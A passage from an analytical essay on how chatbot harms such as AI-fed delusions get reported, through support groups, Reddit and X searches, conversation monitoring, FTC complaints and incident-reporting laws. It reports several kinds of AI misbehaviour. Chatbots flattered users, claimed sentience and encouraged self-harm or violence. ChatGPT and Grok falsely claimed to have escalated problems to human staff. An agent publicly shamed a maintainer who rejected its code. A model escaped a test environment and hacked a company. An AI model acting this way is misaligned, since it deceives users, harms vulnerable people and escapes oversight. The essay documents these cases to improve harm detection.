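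The 90 second-hand accounts are the best evidence that the project picked up harms that report buttons miss. Relatives and friends were more likely than the users themselves to mention isolation (by 54 percentage points) and loss of insight, the inability to see that a belief is delusional (by 38 points). The second gap makes sense because a person who has lost insight is badly placed to report it. Morrin and colleagues add that relatives may write in about more severe cases. The form also reached minors, who rarely appear in official reports. Of the 95 people writing about themselves, 12 were under 18.

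Only 86 of the 185 accounts had a usable date for when the harm began. Most of those dates fell between April and September 2025, just after OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory across conversations and released an update that made it more flattering. Growth in the number of users could produce the same pattern. Still, a volunteer group with a web form had come close to aggregated individual reporting, though nobody receiving the reports had the power to change the product.

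Chat logs are better evidence than memories, but people rarely give them to strangers. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained usable logs from 19 users who reported psychological harm for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. Some users volunteered through a survey. Others came through the Human Line Project, which obtained their consent and had identifying details removed before the researchers saw the logs. Journalists referred others whose cases they had already investigated. One log belonged to a user who had died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

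The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The team read samples, drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots did, and had one of Google's Gemini models apply the codes to every message. On a test set of 560 messages, the model matched the majority human label 78% of the time. Two researchers then read every message that the model flagged as suicidal or violent.

They found that most chatbot messages contained at least one form of flattery, and in 37.5% the chatbot told users that they or their ideas were of great significance. In 18 of the 19 logs, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise passed itself off as sentient. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, conversations continued for more than twice as long on average. The romantic messages may not be the cause, because people who are already absorbed may both flirt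 more and talk longer.

The findings on how the chatbot responded to danger are the most useful for a developer. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of those cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. Users expressed violent thoughts about others in 82 messages. The chatbot discouraged violence in 17% of those cases and encouraged it in a third. (One passage of the paper gives 17% for encouragement, apparently by mistake.) One user wanted to kill people at an AI company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend, and the chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first.

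Moore and colleagues warn that 19 people who were willing to come forward can't represent everyone, and that their codes can't be used to diagnose delusion. But the study gives developers a list of specific behaviors to test for, which Brooks's emails to support never did. Of the messages whose model was known, most came from conversations with GPT-4o and about 12% from conversations with the newer GPT-5, which still flattered users.

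### Volunteers, drivers and police reporting desks

Mozilla's YouTube project, RegretsReporter, relied on a milder kind of trust. People installed the extension because they knew Mozilla for its Firefox browser. Although more than 37,000 people signed up specifically to report, they sent in only 3,362 reports in about ten months, or fewer than one for every ten volunteers.

The second phase, in 2022, required less effort from volunteers. Over 22,000 of them let the extension record what YouTube recommended after they used the site's feedback buttons. Pressing "Dislike" prevented only about 12% of unwanted recommendations, and "Not interested" about 11%. Testing whether an official channel has any effect is a good job for an intermediary like Mozilla, and a developer has little reason to do it in public.

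FairFare, a tool for ride-hail drivers, needed even fewer people. Uber and Lyft drivers usually can't see how much of each passenger's fare the platform keeps. Researchers built FairFare with a drivers' union in Colorado to calculate that share from drivers' trip records. Over 18 months, it collected data on more than 76,000 trips from 45 drivers. Union organisers told the researchers that the figures helped to shape and pass a 2024 state law requiring the platforms to disclose more.

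Forty-five drivers were enough because the question was narrow and each driver contributed well over a thousand trips. None of them had to describe anything embarrassing. The union helped because it already had the drivers' trust and a use for the answer before anyone collected records. A support group for delusions has no simple number to calculate and no pending bill that would use the result.

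Britain has tried the same idea for longer in hate crime reporting, with the police recruiting the intermediaries. After police failed in their investigation of the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager, a public inquiry recommended in 1999 that people be able to report racist incidents somewhere other than a police station. Police forces signed up libraries, housing offices, charities and community centres as third-party reporting centres. Staff there take the victim's account and send it to the police, so the victim doesn't have to approach an officer first.

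Many of these centres have had little use. *Reality versus Rhetoric*, by Kevin Wong and colleagues, assessed some in England. Victims often didn't know the centres existed, and a sign in a library window gave them no reason to trust the librarian with a report of an assault. By 2024 Police Scotland's list of about 400 centres included a sex shop in Glasgow and a mushroom farm. Such entries reflect how forces filled the list more than where victims go.

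The Community Security Trust, a British Jewish charity, has done much better than the libraries. It has recorded antisemitic incidents since 1984, takes well over a thousand reports a year, and passes cases to the police when victims agree. It also guards synagogues and schools, so people know it for more than collecting data. An AI regulator that appointed a few hundred libraries to take reports of AI harm would probably get the same poor results as the earlier libraries. It would do better to find groups that people harmed by AI already turn to, and fund their work without taking it over.

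### Running the outreach

The cases suggest an order of steps for anyone who wants to repeat the Human Line's approach, such as a charity, a union or a regulator with grant money.

1. Go where people already talk. Brisson began with Reddit posts. Another early member, a developer, searched the web for odd words that a friend's spouse had picked up from her chatbot, and found hundreds of pages by people who seemed to be in a similar state. People with a habit more than a delusion may be somewhere else. Some chatbot users have begun attending Internet and Technology Addicts Anonymous, a twelve-step fellowship with about 130 meetings a week, according to Glavcom's *Люди із залежністю від чат-ботів почали відвідувати групи підтримки*. A stranger with a questionnaire would ruin such a meeting. Leaving a leaflet with the organisers would be less intrusive.
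2. Choose the messenger. A recovered user can talk to another user, and a parent to a parent. Brooks's publicity made him the natural person for men who thought they had found new mathematics. He'd be an odd choice to contact a 14-year-old attached to a companion character.
3. Offer help before asking for information. The Human Line spent much of its early effort poring over transcripts, and its main work is now peer support. Someone who gets a phone call and a weekly meeting, whether or not they fill in a form, has less reason to feel like material for a study. This means that an intermediary needs trained people before it needs a database.
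4. Ask for consent to each onward use. A member may be happy to appear in a count and horrified to appear in a lawsuit. The King's College agreement limited the accounts to one non-commercial academic study, and the researchers received no contact details. A developer who wanted to follow up an account would have to go back through the Human Line and ask. That is slow, but blanket permission from someone a week out of a delusion isn't worth much.
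5. Report back. People who gave an account should hear where it went and whether anything changed, including when the answer is no. A published study does part of this job, though a paper in a medical format is a poor thank-you letter to a grieving mother.

A regulator could support all five steps without learning anyone's name. It could fund the group, agree with it on a short set of facts the regulator needs, and accept summaries instead of files. Emergencies would need a separate agreement, made in advance and explained to members, about when a moderator will call for help without permission.

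### Contacting people in crisis

A well-meant message can make a delusion worse. Brisson's uncle had links to Facebook groups where hundreds of people described the same supposedly unique bond with an AI. When he posted his story there and people contradicted him, he took their objections to ChatGPT, which persuaded him that he was more special than the others. About a third of the delusions that Morrin and colleagues coded were persecutory. A person who thinks he is under surveillance can see a stranger who has read his posts and wants his chat logs as more evidence of it.

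Brisson and Brooks say they have had the most success with people who have already begun to doubt their delusions. Brooks gets as many emails from people who are still deluded and insist he was right all along as from people like Nicholls. Partly for this reason, moderators meet each applicant by video. They also follow up with members who relapse and tell them they can come back.

The group says it doesn't replace professional care, and Brisson says he isn't a therapist. But a screening call with someone who might be suicidal is close to clinical work, and 11 of the King's College accounts mentioned suicidal thoughts. A more cautious version of Brisson's first week would message only people who write about their delusion in the past tense. Each would get one message, with no follow-up if they didn't reply, and a clinician would be on call. It would also leave transcripts until much later,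 since Lines took half a year to face his own. Some people in a crisis would then get no message, and it would be better to contact their relatives.

Doing nothing has risks too. The people in those Facebook groups had found each other without any moderator.

### The intermediary's interests

Brisson told The Hustle that his first reaction to his uncle's illness was "this is the next mass tort", meaning a wave of lawsuits like those over cigarettes. He later connected the Tech Justice Law Project with people who wanted to sue OpenAI. Brooks is a plaintiff in one of those suits, a moderator of the support group and, since October 2025, the Human Line's first employee. He may be sincere in all three roles, but OpenAI's lawyers will point out that he has a financial interest in the story the group tells.

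I think the campaigners' stake matters even though OpenAI's is larger, because an intermediary is meant to be more believable than the company. Campaigners are unlikely to invent cases wholesale, but they can choose which cases get attention. Suicides and broken marriages make better lawsuits and headlines than a student who wasted a term on a worthless theory. Members may also learn from each other how a proper "spiral" is supposed to go.

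Two checks have helped so far. The King's College team coded the accounts without the Human Line's involvement, and although Brisson is a co-author, no payment depended on the findings. Chat logs can also confirm much of what users report, and journalists had separately investigated the events for some of the 19 users. Some of the researchers also have ties to OpenAI, which gave Moore and colleagues a grant and free use of its models and has funded other work by two of the King's College psychiatrists.

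A better arrangement would separate the person who takes an account from anyone who gains if it leads to a lawsuit, and members would learn about every such link before they speak. That costs money the Human Line doesn't have. Brisson funds it from his earlier businesses and told The Hustle he could continue for about another year and a half. After that he'll need another source of funding, and law firms, developers and governments would each have their own interests as funders.

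### Who never joins

Members of a support group chose to join it, so their accounts can't be used to estimate how common any harm is. More than two-thirds of the King's College accounts came from North America, and Moore and colleagues had to leave out eight logs that weren't in English. The Human Line reaches people who read English, who use Reddit or follow the news, and who want company after what happened to them.

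The project may also be reaching people who would have reported anyway. Brooks had already written to OpenAI several times before he helped found the group. On its form for relatives, the project asks whether the person lost a job, a home or custody of a child, but not whether anyone told the developer or a public authority. If it added that question, it could count how many of its accounts had not already reached either one.

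## Third view: find harms without waiting for users to report

OpenAI had Brooks's entire conversation before he sent his first email. He had expressed doubts in the chat more than 50 times, and near the end he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to the company. A simple program that searched chats for such requests would have found his, and OpenAI could then have given him the human review that ChatGPT had promised.

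People who hold this view think developers and regulators have a duty to look for harms, because harmed people have already described what happened to them, in the chat itself or on Reddit or X. To file an official report, they have to describe it again to a stranger, when they may be ill, ashamed or still convinced that nothing is wrong. Airlines supplement report forms with software that checks recordings of routine flights for hard landings and steep approaches, whether or not a pilot mentions them.

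Searching for harms directly also bypasses the stages of the funnel that depend on the victim. In the invented funnel, 15 of every 1,000 harms reached disclosure. Software that detected only one harm in ten would find 100 of those 1,000.

### 5.7 million Reddit posts

In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (October 2026), Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues from Google and the University of Edinburgh tried social listening on a scale that no support group could manage. They used Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's small, cheap models, to go through 18 months of Reddit posts.

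1. They chose where to look. They labelled 124 posts by hand, from 90 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums), and used them to write and improve the model's instructions. They ran these on a sample of posts from all active subreddits in May and June 2026, and kept the 1,000 subreddits with the highest share of posts about AI harm.
2. They filtered. From those subreddits they collected 5.7 million posts, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and left out the comments. The model marked 575,000 posts, about one in ten, as describing AI harm. Speculation about future harm counted only if the writer was clearly distressed by it.
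3. They coded and summarised. For each post the model recorded who had suffered, who was using the AI, why the author was posting, how serious the author thought it was, and which kinds of data and AI capability were involved. It then wrote a summary of two or three sentences.
4. They built categories from the posts, without giving the model any expert list to start from. It pulled out short phrases such as "API token leaks", merged them until 43,000 remained, and sorted the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories.
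5. They sent every post back to the model for labelling. A post could get several labels.

The computing cost $3,515.

To check the filter, two researchers read 100 posts, half of them marked as AI harm and half not. The filter's precision was 0.70, so about 30% of the marked posts weren't about AI harm. Its recall was 0.97, since it caught 35 of the 36 genuine posts in the sample. That overstates recall for the whole collection, because unmarked posts made up half of the sample but nine-tenths of the collection. The filter missed one genuine post among the 50 unmarked ones, or 2%, and 2% of the 5.2 million unmarked posts in the collection is about 100,000. It caught roughly 400,000 genuine posts, which puts recall closer to 80%. This estimate is also uncertain, since one miss in 50 is compatible with 10% of unmarked posts being genuine, which would put recall near 40%.

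Losing a fifth of the posts matters little when thousands of people are complaining about the same thing, but it could easily hide a rare and serious harm that only a dozen people have described.

### What the posts contained

The most common label was user frustration, on 45% of the posts, followed by false or inaccurate AI output, on 16%, and psychological distress, on 14%. The frustration posts weren't necessarily trivial, because a post from someone who had lost a year of work could get both this label and a more serious one. But many were routine complaints about paywalls and slow replies, and Rowe and colleagues suggest that policymakers give them low priority.

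Two of the smaller subcategories matter most for users like Brooks. One, with 5,393 posts, covers severe mental health crises, including delusions and self-harm that a chatbot encouraged. The Human Line Project had collected 414 accounts by May 2026. The counts aren't directly comparable, because one person can post many times, the filter makes mistakes, and nobody contacted the people who posted. Still, the gap suggests that many people describe such crises on Reddit without finding the project's form. The other, with 22,796 posts, covers having no human to appeal to, often because a company's support desk is an unhelpful bot.

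Rowe and colleagues compared their categories with the MIT AI Risk Repository, an expert list of 24 kinds of risk. They judged that their categories fully covered 13 of the 24 and partly covered 8. Their categories missed environmental harm, the concentration of power, and the welfare of AI systems, which few people post about as personal experiences. The MIT list had no entry for several things that Reddit users often complained about, including the pay algorithms of delivery and data-labelling companies, settings that quietly let a company train AI on a user's data, and managers who order staff to use AI tools that can't do the job.

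The expert list also had nothing on grief over a discontinued companion. About 8,500 posts, or 1.5% of the total, mourned a chatbot that a company had withdrawn or changed. These posts surged in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. Smaller surges followed changes at Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots. One user wrote of grief living in "a little corner of my heart". An official form that asks what was wrong with the AI system would puzzle these people, since the chatbot had worked just as they wanted until the company took it away.

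Rowe and colleagues stress speed, because the effects of these changes were visible in the posts within days. But they ran their analysis a year after the first surge, and OpenAI had already responded to the backlash without it, briefly bringing GPT-4o back in 2025. Social listening is probably more useful when a harm builds up quietly across hundreds of forums and can't be tied to a launch date.

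None of the model's six codes identifies the company whose product was involved, so a regulator would have to add that step, which should be easy, before acting on the results. The method also works on text other than Reddit posts, including support tickets, and a developer could start with those. Brooks's emails were in OpenAI's support inbox, and a model that sorted them by harm might have sent them to the safety team.

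### Scheming incidents on X

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London ran a narrower search that required more evidence. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for scheming, which they define as an AI system's covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of its users or developers. They also counted similar behavior that falls short of scheming, such as ignoring an order to stop.

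They collected 3.39 million posts that people made on X between October 2025 and March 2026. Each mentioned AI, contained a word that suggested deceit or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap model cut these to 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model, then scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9, with instructions to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. It gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more, and merging reports of the same event left 698 incidents.

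About one post in 4,900 remained after filtering, compared with one in ten on Reddit. Reddit posts only had to describe a harm, while these posts generally had to show it in a screenshot or transcript. On 52 test posts, Claude's scores agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other.

Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while the number of posts that passed the first filter grew by a factor of only 1.7. Shaffer Shane and colleagues don't claim that AI systems became more inclined to scheme. By the end, more people were using AI agents, the agents could do more, and users may have become used to posting screenshots.

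Most of the incidents were minor, and 516 had the lowest qualifying score. The only one to score 8 involved an AI agent that offered some code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer turned the code down, the agent published a blog post shaming him. Another incident closely resembles Brooks's. For months, Grok told a user that their suggested edits to Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia, were in a review queue. It made up ticket numbers, waiting times of 48 to 72 hours, and human teams to escalate to. Chatbots from two companies had thus invented a reporting channel. Neither user could have known about the other, but someone comparing incidents across products could see the pattern and look for it elsewhere.

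Shaffer Shane and colleagues are frank about what they miss:

- They searched only X, where technology professionals are over-represented, so they probably see too much of coding agents and too little of ordinary chatbots.
- Employees often can't post a transcript because it contains their employer's secrets.
- Less technical users may not realise that what they saw was odd.
- A screenshot can be a fake, and a real one may show a malfunction.
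- Nobody knows how many conversations went well, so the count can't give a rate.

Both searches also miss users who don't think anything has gone wrong, and under this view they are the most important people to reach. If James had posted happily about a conscious machine during the weeks when he was buying equipment to free ChatGPT, the post wouldn't have described a harm. The Reddit filter would have been right to skip it, and only his conversations with ChatGPT could have shown the danger.

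### Searching the conversations

Log monitoring usually starts with a classifier, a program that scores each message or conversation for some known harm, such as talk of suicide. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the developer's software may show the user a helpline, change how the chatbot answers, or send the conversation to a stronger model or a staff member. Moore and colleagues did something similar from outside the company when they labeled chat logs.

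Clustering can find harms that classifiers miss because nobody thought to look for them. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, described one such system, Clio, in 2024. A model reads each conversation and notes a few features, such as the topic. Software groups conversations with similar notes, and a model writes a title and summary for each group, leaving out anything that could identify a person. To protect privacy, the system also drops groups that come from too few people, so it would miss a harm that had happened to only five users. Anthropic's analysts browse the remaining groups without opening a conversation. A group titled "users who believe they have awakened the AI" would alert them to a problem even if nobody had written a classifier for it.

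Both methods work badly if they treat each conversation separately. The 19 users Moore and colleagues studied had about 250 conversations each, and a reader who opened one at random might have seen nothing worse than flattery. Catching harm that develops slowly would require following an account over weeks, which is also the most intrusive approach.

False alarms are a bigger practical problem than they look, because serious harm is rare. Suppose a chatbot has 800 million weekly users and seriously harms one in 10,000 of them. A classifier catches 90% of the harmed users and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, and a second, independent check is equally accurate on the users the classifier flags. These rates are invented, like those in the funnel.

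| | Harmed users | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone that week | 80,000 | 799.9 million |
| Flagged by the classifier | 72,000 | 8 million |
| Still flagged after the second check | 64,800 | 80,000 |

A second check raises the share of flags that are genuine from under one in a hundred to nearly half, but it still leaves 145,000 accounts to review. At ten minutes each, they would keep about 600 reviewers busy full time. A developer could pay for that, but is more likely to let software handle most cases and use the totals to decide what to fix in the product, which doesn't require a person to read anyone's chat.

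Even perfect log monitoring would miss some harms. Rowe and colleagues point out that a company's logs leave out many of the people harmed by its product who don't use it, such as a woman whose photograph a stranger has turned into pornography. Logs may also contain nothing from a user who runs a downloaded model at home. But logs do help in one case where the report button failed. Jane Doe's former partner wrote about her in messages on his own account, which OpenAI could search but she could not.

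Developers publish only a little of what they find. OpenAI has published estimates of how many users show signs of mania, psychosis or suicidal planning, and Anthropic has published Clio's summaries of what people use Claude for. Both companies describe some of the hackers and scammers they have banned. In each case the company picks the harm, the period and the definition. Outsiders can't repeat the count because they don't have the conversations.

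### Making disclosure compulsory

A legal duty to disclose would remove part of that choice. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, recommended requiring companies to report certain incidents, letting the public report too, and having governments explore collecting some incident data automatically. It also recommended that an independent agency investigate the worst cases. At the time, no significant American bill required any such reporting. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the most advanced AI models that require it, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

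California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, a scale only very large training runs reach. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), these developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A company with revenue above $500 million faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Harmed users cannot sue over a missing report because only the attorney general can.

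Harm to one user could in principle count under SB 53, because one death or bodily injury is enough if the cause is theft of model weights or loss of control. Otherwise the harm has to come from a catastrophic risk, which *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But a delusion isn't a bodily injury, and most people wouldn't call a suicide after months of ordinary chat loss of control.

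The law has one more kind of critical incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls. ChatGPT deceived Brooks when it claimed to have reported his conversation, but that doesn't count because he was a user, not its developer.

The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold for reporting. An incident counts as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one person's death or serious harm to one person's health, among other outcomes. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must report these incidents, and so must developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. A general chatbot usually isn't high-risk, so harm to its users would be reported under the rules for the model behind it. The deadlines range from 2 to 15 days, according to Shaffer Shane and colleagues.

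On a plain reading, the two laws would treat cases like those in earlier sections as follows, if each happened where the law applies.

| What happened | Reportable in California? | Reportable in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| A user dies by suicide after months of chats that encouraged it | No, unless loss of control caused it | Yes, if the chatbot probably contributed |
| A user spends three weeks in hospital with a delusion that a chatbot fed | No | Probably |
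| A user loses three weeks to a delusion and recovers at home | No | Doubtful |
| A user's delusion leads him to stalk a former partner | No | Only if her health suffers seriously, or on other narrow grounds |

The EU's rule looks much better for users, but the developer is the first to judge whether its product contributed. Brooks lost three weeks, his self-respect and his trust in his own mind, but these harms would probably fall below both thresholds.

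### A duty to disclose without a duty to look

California's deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that doesn't search for incidents has little to disclose. Searching also creates legal risk, which *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) argues is the main reason companies don't share incidents. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database and expected companies to contribute to it, but they mostly haven't. Plaintiffs' lawyers hope to find written records of harm, and in March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar suits pending. Many companies keep complaints and bug reports but avoid calling them incidents.

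McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements in a way that doesn't add to the companies' liability. Under this plan, governments would start with security incidents, where the politics are easier, and move on to other harms later. The advice is realistic, but it would leave people like Brooks until last and give the public no more information than it has now.

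The EU goes somewhat further than California here, because it also requires developers of the most powerful models to keep track of serious incidents, though it doesn't say how hard they have to look. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants California's SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and testing, for conduct that could break through another organisation's security. One of OpenAI's own models had got out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The proposal concerns harm to businesses and wouldn't require anyone to search for harm to users.

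A similar rule for users would be fairly easy to draft. Each quarter, large developers would have to search a sample of conversations for a short list of harms, using published definitions, and report the totals. An outside auditor would rerun the search on part of the sample. Companies would be penalized for failing to search or for hiding the results, but not for a high count alone. McGregor makes the same point about aviation, where people report failures because they expect the reports to lead to prevention, not punishment. Plaintiffs' lawyers would object to any protection for the records, with good reason, since those records may be the only proof a harmed family can get.

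Even a good rule might leave the public uninformed. California's portal takes reports confidentially, as Cal OES explains, and public-records laws don't apply to them. From 2027 the state will publish a yearly summary without names. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, California still has to get enough information about serious incidents to the government.

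### People who didn't agree to be studied

Rowe and colleagues did not ask the Reddit users for consent, and they concede that posting publicly isn't consent to research. They paraphrased every quotation and released only summaries, so that a web search won't lead back to the person who posted. They also worked from a copy of Reddit that keeps track of deleted posts. These are sensible steps, but the forums they started from include some for people with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder and one for recovery from AI psychosis. Someone who posts there is writing for fellow sufferers, and might feel exposed by a summary in a public dataset even if it doesn't name them.

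Shaffer Shane and colleagues have a better claim to consent, because someone who posts a screenshot of a misbehaving AI on X usually wants people to see it. They removed usernames before the analysis, but their published examples link to the original posts, which undoes much of the protection.

How much this matters depends on what is done with the posts. Counting them in bulk affects their authors very little. Contacting an author affects that person more, though it is how reporters found Brooks and how Brisson found the first members of his group. A regulator that searched public posts could only count them, publish what it searches for, and leave any contact to a support group.

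Reddit users are also a poor sample of the public. They are more often young, male, American and highly educated than people in general, and the team didn't systematically test its model on other languages. More than 70% of the posts describe harm to the author, so relatives' accounts are in the minority. Searching other forums would help, but it would still miss people who don't post anywhere. Log monitoring also covers users who never post, whatever their age or country, provided that the classifiers work in their languages.

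### Being watched

Log monitoring depends on users being candid, but it could make them less so. People tell chatbots what they wouldn't tell a doctor, partly because they assume no one is listening. If they learn that software scores their messages and that a company may, in some cases, call the police, they may leave out the worst parts, move to a chatbot that checks less, or run a model on their own computer, where nobody can help them.

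The posts that Rowe and colleagues studied contain some evidence of this fear. One person had used a chatbot as a therapist and told it about intrusive thoughts. They had since deleted the chats and the account but were still terrified that the police would find out, despite having done nothing illegal. Another 21,638 posts are labeled as being about surveillance and tracking by AI, from smart speakers to office software, and some of the people who wrote them had changed their behavior. One quit a job on the first day after learning that AI was recording calls and watching the front desk. Another opened apps only in private browser tabs. These posts show that some people react strongly to monitoring, but they don't show how many would stop confiding in a chatbot because of a safety check.

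The danger is greatest when monitoring has consequences for an individual. A frightened user has less to fear from a system like Clio, which shows analysts only patterns across groups of conversations, than from a classifier that can send a transcript to a stranger. Developers could set separate rules for the two kinds of system and explain them before a user's first conversation, including what would make a person read a chat and who else might then see it. In the weeks after changing those rules, a developer could check whether people wrote less about suicide or switched to chats that it doesn't save, though it would have little reason to publish the results.

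## Which channels people actually use

A survey could settle much of the argument between the three views by asking a representative sample of people harmed by AI whom they told. Nobody seems to have run one. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies that work on AI, surveyed 3,513 UK residents, and 67% said they had come across some AI harm at least a few times. That figure doesn't measure how many people reported a harm.

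Cost is probably part of the reason. If chatbots have seriously harmed one adult in a thousand, a pollster would have to interview 400,000 randomly chosen adults to find 400 of those people, more than a hundred times as many as took part in the British survey. The available evidence instead consists of surveys about common harms, mostly on social media, and counts of complaints, posts and lawsuits from people with rare and severe ones.

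### Young people and deepfakes

Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) is the nearest thing to the missing survey. Thorn, an American nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 about faked sexual images of real people. It asked the 82 who had been targets of such images what they did in response, and let them give more than one answer.

| Response | Share of the 82 |
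|---|---|
| Blocked the person responsible | 48% |
| Reported that person | 35% |
| Told a parent or other trusted relative | 34% |
| Ignored it, or were unsure | 16% |

Of the respondents, 60% used at least one online tool, such as blocking or reporting, and 57% told somebody offline, such as a relative, a friend, a school or the police. With only 82 people, each figure could be off by about ten percentage points, so reporting and telling a relative were about equally common. This weakens the case for funding only one of the first two views.

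"Reported" here means that someone reported the person who made or spread the image, normally to the site where it was circulating. The software that made the image often belongs to another company, which may never hear about it. Of the 24 people Thorn found who admitted making such images, 70% had downloaded the software from an app store. In such cases, a victim who wanted to alert every company involved would have to contact the social network, the software's maker and the app store.

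Thorn also asked people who had never been targeted what they would do. Of these, 62% expected to tell a parent or trusted adult, nearly twice the share of victims who had done so. The share of victims who went to the police was 32 percentage points lower than the share of non-victims who expected to, and the gap for reporting to the platform was 22 points. A regulator that asks the public whether they would use a new AI complaints page should expect actual use to be a good deal lower than the answers suggest.

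### Harm on social media

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, asked about a wider range of content. Its *Children's online experiences research report* (2026) surveyed 852 children aged 11 to 17 who had seen harmful content in the previous four weeks, asking each about one kind of content on the service where they last saw it. Of these children, 47% had ignored it or scrolled past, 15% told an adult (up from 10% before new child-safety duties took effect in July 2025), and 15% pressed a button such as "Not interested". Only 12% reported it, although 87% of children that age knew that reporting tools existed. A further 11% blocked someone, according to the Lisbon Council's *Children aged 11-17 response to exposure to harmful content*, which charts the same data.

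*Understanding & improving how children report online harm* (2025), a British survey of 1,000 children aged 9 to 17 by the nonprofit Internet Matters, found a reporting rate three times as high as Ofcom's. Of the 71% who had experienced harm online, 36% had reported it to the platform. Internet Matters asked whether children had *ever* reported a harm, while Ofcom asked about one recent case. A child who reports 12% of the time, independently on each occasion, has a 32% chance of having reported at least once after three encounters and a 40% chance after four, so both results could be true of the same children. Anyone who quotes a reporting rate for AI harms will need to say whether it counts people or events.

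The rate also depends heavily on the harm. Among children who had been sexually abused or harassed online by other children, 59% had reported it, compared with 56% for scams, 30% for content about self-harm and suicide, 23% for false information and 17% for nude images of another child. Children were much more likely to report bullying by strangers (55%) than by people they knew (31%). A chatbot that someone has confided in for months is closer to an acquaintance than to a stranger, though nobody has tested whether people treat it that way.

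Internet Matters found that 54% of vulnerable children had reported a harm, against 33% of other children, which goes against the usual picture of victims staying silent. It classed children as vulnerable if they had special educational needs or a condition that required professional help.

For *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), Thorn surveyed 1,003 American children aged 9 to 17 in late 2025. Among those who had had a sexual interaction online, 87% had used an online tool such as blocking, 46% had turned to somebody offline, 15% had asked an AI tool for advice, and one in five had told nobody. Chatbots are now among the places where children describe harm, including harm that has nothing to do with AI. This supports the third view, since a developer can search those conversations, but only if the developer acts on what it finds.

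Evidence about adults is more limited. In the UK government's qualitative study *The right moment for digital safety*, participants mostly scrolled past misinformation and abuse and rarely reported or blocked anything.

These findings don't apply directly to chatbots, because nearly all the harms in the surveys came from other people or arrived as a particular post with a report button next to it. A user whose chatbot has gradually talked him into a delusion has nobody to block and no single post to report, so reporting rates for that kind of harm are probably lower. Still, the surveys show that a sizeable minority of people use official channels, at least some of the time, when the harm is easy to recognise and the report button is close by.

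### What people told the FTC

No survey covers the most severe incidents, so the only evidence is records of people who came forward. The FTC's complaint files are the easiest official records to obtain because journalists can request them under freedom of information law. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* describes 93 complaints about ChatGPT from roughly a year up to the summer of 2025. Many were about ordinary consumer problems, such as a subscription that was hard to cancel or a fake ChatGPT site. One person reported that their puppy fell ill after they followed ChatGPT's feeding advice.

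Gizmodo printed eight complaints, most of which describe a delusion or something close to one. Several of the writers seem to have wanted to reach OpenAI and gone to the government instead. The mother who complained in March 2025 that ChatGPT was telling her son not to take his medication had looked for a phone number for the company and couldn't find one. A person in Virginia in their early sixties had been awake for more than 24 hours and believed assassins were after them. They asked the FTC for contact with a human at OpenAI and for the case to go to the company's Trust and Safety leadership, the same team that never received Brooks's emails.

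A subscriber in Pennsylvania, who had serious health problems and feared losing a large amount of writing, reported the problem to ChatGPT itself. Over three days in early April 2025, ChatGPT said it had passed the problem to human staff and was contacting them every hour, but it had contacted no one. This was about a month before Brooks asked his question about pi. OpenAI could have learned about the fault from the FTC complaint that describes the incident, if anyone had passed it on.

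FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* counts about 200 complaints, obtained through a separate request, against several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. These also include both billing disputes and reports of distress. One person reported uncontrollable shaking after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o and said that a psychiatrist had to adjust their medication. An Anthropic customer wrote that the company's support desk had not answered repeated messages.

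The FTC removed identifying details before it released either set, so neither outlet could check the stories. Many of the people who complained had tried and failed to reach the company, or had already decided that they had a legal case. The six people in Gizmodo's selection who gave an age were all 30 or older.

### One kind of harm, counted six ways

More channels have produced counts of chatbot-related delusions than of any other harm. Most of the counts below come from earlier sections, including the 560,000 people implied by the estimate in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). That figure would be 630,000 with the 900 million weekly users OpenAI has since claimed.

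| Source | What it counts | Period | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's conversation records | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | One week, 2025 | About 560,000 |
| Search of Reddit | Posts about severe mental health crises | January 2025 to June 2026 | 5,393 |
| Human Line Project | Accounts of harm from users and relatives | Up to May 2026 | 414 |
| Vanderbilt patient records | Patients whose chatbot use worsened a psychotic state | Not comparable | 28 |
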